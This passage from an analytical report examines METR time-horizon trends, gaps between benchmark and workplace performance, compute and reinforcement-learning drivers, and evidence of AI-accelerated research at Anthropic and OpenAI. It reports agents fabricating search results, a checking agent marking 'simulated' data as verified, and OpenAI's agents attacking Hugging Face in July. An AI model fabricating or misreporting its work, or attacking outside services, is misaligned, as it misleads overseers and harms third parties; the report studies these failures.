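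The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was too cautious. Its median forecast for the end of 2026 was only 10% above Mythos's result. At METR's recent growth rate, results would rise that much in 17 days and reach about 11 hours by the end of December, more than the median expert expected even in 2030.

METR has published no newer 80% figure on the same suite. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't include one. Kinniment and colleagues used the new TH2 suite in November, but that suite has different tasks, so its results would not be comparable with the earlier figures.

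### Checking and retrying

Supporters of the trend reasonably respond to the compounding argument that people also make mistakes at every stage of a long project, but find and fix most of them. Ord noticed that people's success rates in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than a constant risk of failure would imply, which is consistent with people recovering from errors. If an agent errs on one step in 100 but fixes nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate is one in 1,000, and it can complete 693 steps half the time, compared with 69 without repairs.

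An agent can also retry a task, but its attempts are far from independent, which limits the benefit. With independent attempts and a perfect check, seven attempts at 50% each would give a 99% chance that at least one is right. If GPT-5 never solves a third of the tasks near its horizon, however, unlimited retries would raise its success rate there only from about half to two-thirds.

The check also has to catch nearly all wrong work. Suppose an agent is right half the time, and the check accepts all of its correct work but also one in ten of its wrong attempts. Then 91% of the accepted results will be correct. To reach 99%, the check can accept only one wrong attempt in 100, or one in 25 if the agent is right 80% of the time. A program's tests can sometimes catch that many errors, but a manager skimming a market report probably can't.

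Some newer tests measure consistency directly. One of them, AA-AnalystAgent, tests work with real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of its questions correctly on all five attempts. The published figure doesn't show whether the model's mistakes were random or repeated. If they were random, accuracy on each attempt would be 91%, and a majority vote would fix most of the errors. If the model always got the same questions wrong, accuracy would be 62.5% and voting would fix nothing.

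Retrying is also safe only when a failed attempt leaves no damage. For example, an agent that goes back to an earlier saved state may repeat a payment it has already made.

### Where the errors enter

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to the failure. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, mostly answering questions using the web and software tools. Claude, a language model, read the whole record of each run and noted where the error began, whether anything contradicted it and what the agents did next.

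The errors began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, but the failure usually became visible much later. In 42% of the runs an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% it made something up, such as the result of a search it hadn't performed. If the risk of a fatal error were small and constant throughout, the error would come halfway through a typical failed run. The early errors therefore suggest that the first plans and assumptions are the riskiest part. But an agent that has gone wrong often repeats itself for a long time, which lengthens the run and makes the error look earlier.

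In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the corresponding gyms as verified. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents often responded by changing their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem recurred in another form.

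None of the responses fully removed the error, but this doesn't show how often agents recover, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs. A run in which an agent corrected its fatal mistake would probably have succeeded and been excluded. Even in some of the failed runs, agents repaired a real error before a different one caused the failure. The runs also come from collections published in 2025, and nobody has yet checked a sample of the model's labels by hand.

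The study is more useful on what kind of checking might work. Restoring the agents to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the agents would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed the error in 74% of runs, and that specifying the task exactly at the start could have addressed it in 67%. They didn't rerun the agents with either safeguard, so the number of runs each would have saved is unknown.

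## Whether test results carry over to judgment and everyday work

Wang, Wen and colleagues thought an exact statement of the task could have addressed the error in two-thirds of the failed runs they traced. Benchmark tasks come with such a statement, and somebody has checked that the task can be done and supplied a program to test for success. Employees often get a vaguer request, and may learn whether they did the work well only when a colleague complains or a customer leaves.

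METR listed several differences between its test tasks and everyday work in 2025, and Nathan Witkin quotes the list in *Transformer*. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, though METR thought such interaction would probably make tasks harder. Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few punish mistakes.

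Agents might do much worse at everyday work than on METR's tasks but improve at both equally fast. Or they might keep improving on METR's tasks while hardly improving at everyday work. The evidence that they do worse at everyday work is much stronger than the evidence that they improve more slowly at it.

### Code that passes its tests

Software allows the closest comparison because automated tests and human reviewers can grade the same work. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them. METR then reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would when deciding whether to accept a change, and found none of it ready to use. The usual problems were missing tests, formatting that broke the project's rules, and code that was hard to read.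 METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed the tests, roughly a third of the time the original developers had spent on such a task.

This agent scored zero by the stricter standard. On the tasks it passed by the looser one, it still saved a developer perhaps two-thirds of the work, minus the time spent finding out what was wrong.

In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed nearly 300 changes written by agents from 2024 and 2025. METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had merged. The agents had no chance to revise their code after a review, as human contributors usually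 do, so some of the rejected changes might have been accepted after one round of revision.

Rejections on this scale can shorten a time horizon by far more than half, so a horizon based on automatic tests can't be converted to one based on acceptance by halving it. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, even an agent that never failed a test would get only half its work accepted. An agent that failed some tests would get less accepted, and so would have no 50% horizon. Maintainers probably reject a smaller share of passing solutions on very short tasks, where there is less code to object to, so the true effect should be milder.

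### Work without an answer key

For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues also used AI research tasks that can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

The first task, designing an evaluation, is close to METR's own job. It requires choosing an ability worth measuring, finding tasks that reveal it, and foreseeing how a model might pass without having it. Building an evaluation and checking that it measures what it should can take a lot of work, so the researchers had to rely on their own opinion of each design.

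According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, but METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard, because a competent design may still not be worth building, for example if existing tests already cover the same ability.

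The change in ratings suggests a real improvement within a year. It doesn't give a doubling time, because nobody knows how much better a model has to get to move from one rating to the next.

The models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. This task isolates judgment, since the model only has to recognise good reasoning, not produce it. The weakness would also matter in a long project, because an agent gains little from having many ideas if it can't tell which is best. But people often disagree about philosophical arguments, so a model's score depends on whose opinion counts as correct.

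METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR can run a new model several times on every automatically scored task, but a handful of researchers can read only a limited number of designs. Their standards may also rise as the designs improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

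Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and researchers who have worked on a question hold other people's answers to a high standard. Still, the agents did well at the part of research that most resembles a coding benchmark and badly at the part that doesn't. This agrees with Epoch AI's trial, in which none of six models did Epoch's work to the standard it expects of an employee.

Paid freelance work is less open-ended than research, because the client supplies a brief, but people still have to judge the result. The best pass rate on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year, but only to 15.8%, and a sixfold rise is easier from a very low starting point.

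AI agents are much further behind in everyday physical work. In his January note for METR, Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### What agents finish at OpenAI

AI companies have records of what their own staff ask agents to do, but agents have unusual advantages at these companies. The staff know the models well, much of the work is programming, and OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October.

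OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026, in addition to the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks. Success rates varied more with the kind of work than between these two task lengths. The table combines OpenAI's figures with some from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

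| Kind of work | Success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, all tasks | 69% |
| Analysis, all tasks | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure, all tasks | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

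Agents score best on benchmarks of code and mathematics, yet at OpenAI they did worst at some kinds of programming and much better at communication. This is possibly because many different summaries of an experiment would be good enough, whereas serving code has to fit into a large system, run fast and keep working under heavy use. The tasks may also differ in length, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing part of the serving system.

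The usual division between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgment doesn't predict very well where agents will fail. A computer can check a lot about serving code, but the code also has to satisfy requirements that a benchmark task would leave out. The low figure for building evaluation environments fits METR's result on evaluation design better.

Researchers rely heavily on agents despite these success rates. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes a small internal poll in which 27 of 28 respondents would rather work with the newest internal model than have a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that fewer researchers were asking colleagues for help on an internal troubleshooting channel,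 and that one team had stopped holding support sessions with human staff.

TechRadar reports that the agents' work could look finished but contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI's researchers still came up with most of the ideas behind its models. Those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

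These are people's own accounts of who thought of what, and people may remember their own part best. The researcher whose idea needed a change from Codex could fairly have credited either themselves or Codex.

### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

OpenAI reported that its agents do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Ramez Naam argues that the gap is far too large for METR's chart to be a guide to real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Google's data, which it published when it released Gemini 4 Argon, cover only one period.

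Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons that METR's trend implies for current models. METR has published no 80% figures for those models on its earlier suite, so he estimates them using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. His estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

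His ratios imply that, on METR's scale, the 80% horizon is about nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six for Google's. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured on that suite is 3.1 hours, for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is 12 times OpenAI's figure. Nearly a factor of three in the gap therefore comes from extending the trend to newer models. But 12 is probably too low, because OpenAI's agents in October were newer and probably stronger than Mythos. The real gap is likely between 12 and 33 times.

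#### Newcomers and experts

The human times in OpenAI's and METR's data probably aren't comparable. OpenAI's researchers presumably know their own code well, whereas METR times newcomers. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own engineers on the same tasks. An agent usually has to learn how the project works too, so a newcomer's time is probably a better guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

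Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and replies that his gaps are much larger. Dividing them by ten still leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1, which are fairly small for measurements this rough.

The comparison looks different at 50% success. OpenAI's October success rates were 46% for the range with a midpoint of 2.8 hours and 35% for the range with a midpoint of 5.7 hours, with midpoints counted in doublings. A curve like METR's drawn through those two points crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. For METR's trend, Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which the table treats as a 50% horizon.

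| | 80% success | 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tasks, October 2026 | 16 min | 2.2 h |
| The same tasks, if a newcomer takes 5 to 18 times as long | 1.3–4.8 h | 11–40 h |
| Early Claude Mythos Preview on METR's TH1.1 suite | 3.1 h | 17.4 h |
| METR's trend extended to late 2026 | about 9 h | 30–40 h |

Newcomers' slowness could explain the whole gap at 50% success if the true slowdown factor is near the upper end of METR's range, but not at 80%, where agents would still fall short of the extended trend by a factor of 1.8 to 6.6. Both calculations assume that METR's few comparisons between contractors and engineers also hold for OpenAI's research, which nobody has tested.

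#### Requests that nobody could fulfil

Some of the failures that remain at an 80% success rate may come from ambiguous or impossible tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, and says that uncertainty about this adjustment has little effect on his conclusions. But an 80% horizon depends heavily on how many tasks are ambiguous or impossible.

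Impossible tasks would lower an agent's 80% horizon proportionally more than its 50% horizon. On METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If one task in ten were impossible for anyone, the agent would have to succeed at 89% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% overall. On METR's curve it does so only up to about 22 minutes, so its 80% horizon would fall by more than two-thirds. Its 50% horizon would fall by only a third, to about eight hours. If one task in five were impossible, no agent could succeed at more than 80% overall.

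METR revises or drops tasks with confusing instructions, but a company's records include whatever its staff typed, however unclear. An impossible request still counts as the agent's failure if a good employee would have noticed the problem and asked about it. A figure that includes these flawed requests may therefore be more useful to someone deciding how much to delegate.

#### Errors on METR's side

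Known weaknesses in METR's method don't help close the gap. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. The usual curve is very sensitive to a few failures on very easy tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to nine.

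The human times are also noisy. METR found that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might raise 80% horizons by another 20%, although METR couldn't rule out any increase from zero to 50%. All these corrections would put METR's 80% figures further above OpenAI's.

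### Whether agents improve as fast at work

The gap between agents' performance on tests and at everyday work matters less if they are improving equally fast at both. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents is growing far more slowly than METR's trend.

OpenAI's published rates for March and October show the same result at 80% success, but not at 50%. The following table uses a curve drawn through the two rates for each month, as before.

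| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

These numbers are very rough. Each curve is based on only two success rates, and its 80% point is far below two hours, the shortest task length in the data. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he had adjusted OpenAI's rates upwards.

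The two rows can differ so much because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length. Kwa had warned in his note for METR that the 80% horizon can fall when an agent gets better at long tasks, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. A steady share of impossible requests would also hold the 80% horizon down even as the agents improved.

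Slow growth at the 80% success rate is therefore weak evidence that progress at work is slow. At 50%, OpenAI's horizon would grow about fivefold in a year if it doubled every five months. METR's horizons would grow sevenfold at the rate on its earlier suite, or tenfold at the rate on the new one. Naam may well be right that the gap is widening, but at 50% the gap would take a year or more to double.

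#### Changes in what people delegate

Even the growth at 50% may not be entirely due to better models. OpenAI's figures come from tasks its researchers chose to hand over, and Infobae reports that the company warned that part of the rise may reflect changes in that choice. Suppose agents did only monitoring tasks and inference code, and their success rates stayed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring rose from a tenth of their work to half, their overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

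Selection can also make a new model's success rate understate its improvement, because researchers who trust the model may give it problems they would never have given the old one. The mix of problems has very probably changed somehow, since agents were doing 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May.

Giving different models the same task avoids this problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

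This is a large gain from four months of progress, and it went to people doing research with the agent's help. But METR tried only one task, and its researchers present the result as a pilot that has had less review than METR's full reports. Like many benchmarks, the task also has a single number to improve, so it tests how well progress carries over to people working with agents, but not how well it carries over to work that needs judgment.

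Optimisation problems like this one may also suit these models unusually well. METR found that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from about 12 hours to just over seven when METR excludes its public tasks, largely because the model did so well on a few public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

#### Growth on METR's own tasks

METR's doubling times are also more certain than its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. If those times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off in the same direction by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every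 version of the calculation.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would be rated as shorter than they would be by METR's usual standard, and the estimated doubling time could also be wrong. He has asked METR for the data.

For OpenAI's own tasks, the rate of growth is the less certain part because it depends so much on the success rate chosen. At 50% success, the October figure would have to double 6.2 times to reach a work-month of 167 hours, measured by how long people who know the project would take. If each doubling takes five months, agents would reach that level in spring 2029. At 80% success, the starting point is 16 minutes and task length doubles every 19 months, so agents would need more than 14 years. Seven months of records from one company can't support either estimate. Success rates on tasks shorter than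 two hours, with the impossible requests removed, would show whether the slow growth at 80% is real.

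## What could slow the trend or speed it up

The forecasts for 2027 assume that whatever has lengthened agents' time horizons will keep lengthening them at least as fast. While horizons were growing, AI companies were multiplying their chips, staff, data and budgets every year, which they can't do forever. But agents now help build better agents, which might offset slower growth in those resources or even speed up the trend.

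### Bigger training runs

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that time on a chart of model releases is a proxy for several inputs that have grown exponentially. One is training compute, the computing power used to train a model, which Epoch AI estimates doubles every six months. In METR's original trend, horizons doubled every seven months, so training compute slightly more than doubled each time horizons doubled.

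Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that allow a rough division of the credit. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that developers need a third as much compute to reach the same ability, though one estimate is tenfold. Multiplying either quantity by 2.72, the base of natural logarithms, adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If compute grows by a factor T in a year and efficiency by a factor A, the yearly gain is:

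points = 6.5 × (ln T + ln A)

The table keeps efficiency tripling every year and varies the growth of compute.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Points from compute | Points from algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 9.8 | 7.1 | 16.9 |
| Twofold | 4.5 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| None | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The top row is close to what happened, since the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 and by 17 to 19 a year recently. By this calculation, more than half of the progress came from bigger training runs. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, algorithms would have to improve 1.7 times as fast to make up the difference. That would be hard, because researchers also need compute to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

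The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so training runs can grow 4.5-fold a year only if companies give them a larger share of the chips. Money is another limit. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing grew more than 2.4-fold in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts the world's yearly capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion. If that grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach nearly $6 trillion in two years.

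Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in the part of 2026 he had data for. This revenue makes it easier to finance chips, though Cunningham and colleagues note that electric power could still limit how many chips companies can run.

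### Reinforcement learning as a one-time boost

Horizons began to grow faster in 2024, which steady growth in compute can't explain. The forum post that predicted a slowdown for 2026 or 2027 attributes the change to reinforcement learning. This started as a tiny part of training, so companies could expand it very quickly without spending much more in total.

Progress from reinforcement learning could slow even if a company's total training compute keeps growing at the same rate. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of that compute, and the company expands it twentyfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share would be 5% after one year and 25% after two, but a third such year would require 125%. Once its share can no longer rise, reinforcement learning compute can grow only fourfold a year. If every tenfold increase in that compute brings the same improvement, the yearly gain then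 falls by more than half.

The post predicted that doubling times would lengthen during 2026 and return to seven months. The earlier gains would remain after such a slowdown. Over two years, doubling every three and a half months makes horizons about ten times as long as doubling every seven months would.

Toby Ord's related explanation is that recent gains come mainly from letting models compute more while working on each task. This source of growth would run out too, because an agent that costs more than a person isn't worth using. Redwood Research found little sign of that limit in METR's data. Across successive leading models, the cost of a successful run at the model's 50% horizon did not rise relative to the cost of paying a person. Horizons still doubled about every three months when spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, or less than $5 for an hour of work that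 a person would be paid $150 to do.

That is good evidence against the idea that agents have reached longer horizons by spending ever more money. It is weaker evidence against Ord's explanation as a whole, because computing gets cheaper, so a fixed budget buys more of it each year.

It is unclear from the 2026 results whether the predicted slowdown has begun. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. A year later, the horizon would be about 57 hours if it doubled every three and a half months, and 17 hours if it doubled every seven. If the doubling time lengthened gradually from three and a half months to seven over the year, as the post predicted, the horizon would reach about 32 hours. Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models fits the slowdown better than steady growth, but it has no error range, and for Claude Mythos Preview alone, the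 top of METR's interval was more than six times the bottom.

METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months and the rise in the ECI both count against a slowdown. However, a doubling time fitted to many models would be slow to reflect a change in the latest few. One year of results also can't refute the forecast, since the post expected the full effect only in 2027.

Longer tasks could also slow training, as Richard Ngo argued in 2023. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once, but the model can't learn from an attempt until that attempt has been scored. If an agent needs four days for a task that takes a person a month, 25 successive rounds of practice take 100 days. At the recent rate, time horizons would nearly double in that period. Scoring intermediate steps would shorten the wait on tasks where a computer can score them.

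### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the pause is hard to see in the benchmark trends. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra matched the best ECI score within days after it was set.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. According to Tom's Hardware, the company had said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the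 same, because otherwise a halt would only change who led.

If one company paused, the trend in the best scores would barely change, because another company could set the next record. If all of them paused training but continued other research, progress would be delayed by less than the length of the pause, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms to use in the next training run.

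### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the strongest evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

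thezvi lists the data they received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on agents over time. In a few cases Anthropic held back information that it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

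Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration. The later period is only a year long, so the newest models strongly influence its slope. Three of them were unreleased, and their training runs ended between July and October.

METR estimates an overall doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, based on its judgment of all the evidence. The estimate compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies to well-specified tasks. The team did not fully agree on it.

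METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is even less certain. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8), and everything else contributes a factor of 1.15. Lifland and colleagues inferred the same factor of 1.7 for AI. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

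METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Compute growing at its usual rate can still drive a large part of the progress, but it can't explain why progress sped up. The finding bears on an explanation in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* for Mythos Preview's large jump in ability. Leaked information suggested that Mythos was a larger kind of model than Anthropic's earlier ones, so its training compute might have been above trend. If so, the company's pace of progress would drop again as compute returned to trend. METR saw the figures that could test this, but they are not public.

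#### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

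Two versions of an earlier Anthropic report show why outside access matters. The public version, published in August, said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have inferred from it that the speedup was so close to double.

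### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals. When METR included every developer's models, the acceleration was only 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The size of an acceleration depends on the starting rate. Suppose Anthropic had been gaining 10 points a year and the field 14, and both then gained 19. Anthropic would have accelerated by a factor of 1.9 and the field by 1.4. The public ECI has recently risen by 17 to 19 points a year, which is 1.2 to 1.4 times the field's trend of 14.

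However, catching up can't fully explain Anthropic's acceleration. Claude Fable 5 held the ECI record in June, so Anthropic had caught up with its rivals by then at the latest. If catching up were the only cause, its progress should have slowed after that, but adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate of its acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

Spending on agents has also risen at a rate that can't last. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from about $50 in April to roughly $600 in late August and $2,400 by October, 48 times the April figure. Another 48-fold rise would take it to about $115,000 a day per researcher. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can grow 100-fold again only if it is still below 1%.

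Part of AI's contribution may therefore be a one-time gain from using agents much more, just as the earlier boost may have come from expanding reinforcement learning. But these figures describe only OpenAI, and METR's public findings on compute concern training, not the cost of running agents. Better models may also explain the spending. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

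The index also relies on tasks that are easy to grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Anthropic's staff believe their work has sped up far more than the index suggests. Those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR treated these answers, from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence.

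Counts of finished code are less subjective but measure only part of the job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if his figure is right, the gain for the company would be smaller, because researchers with twice as many ideas ready to test still have to wait for chips to test them on.

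### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more demanding question than whether AI speeds up research. They want to know whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort finds better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if:

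(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last term is the 6.5 used above. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, so each additional ECI point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

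Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, roughly a year's progress, a 9% gain per point compounds to make research 3.6 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it eight times as productive.

At 9%, the three terms multiply to 0.59. Each 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.59%, which leads to another 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. Each round adds less than the one before, but the loop eventually more than doubles the effect of whatever started it. Anthropic's progress could therefore have doubled in speed, as METR estimates, without any self-sustaining acceleration, provided the company kept adding chips and staff.

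Both inputs to the comparison are uncertain. The 9% is based on self-reports, which may be inflated. The 15% is based on the assumption that research effort tripled each year, but the surge in agent use suggests that it has recently grown faster. If so, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. But Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. Their calculation also leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips.

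Even a loop that crossed the threshold might produce only a "growth spurt." Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each use 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but no improvement to it can cut the total below 50. Agents already do very well at some work of this kind. Anthropic tests each new model on making training code run faster, and Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

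Agents might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. The time horizons METR measures on checkable tasks would then keep growing quickly while agents still struggled with ordinary office jobs.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, reviewed the possible obstacles, including shortages of data and of compute for experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

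### What the next year could reveal

The best ECI score was 174 in November 2026. At the old pace of 14 points a year, it would reach 188 by November 2027. It would reach 202 at twice that pace and 181 at half. The calculation above gives roughly half the old pace if training compute stops growing. Epoch's forecast range for a given week is about ten points wide, so a score near 202 would clearly favour acceleration, while 181 would be harder to tell from the old trend.

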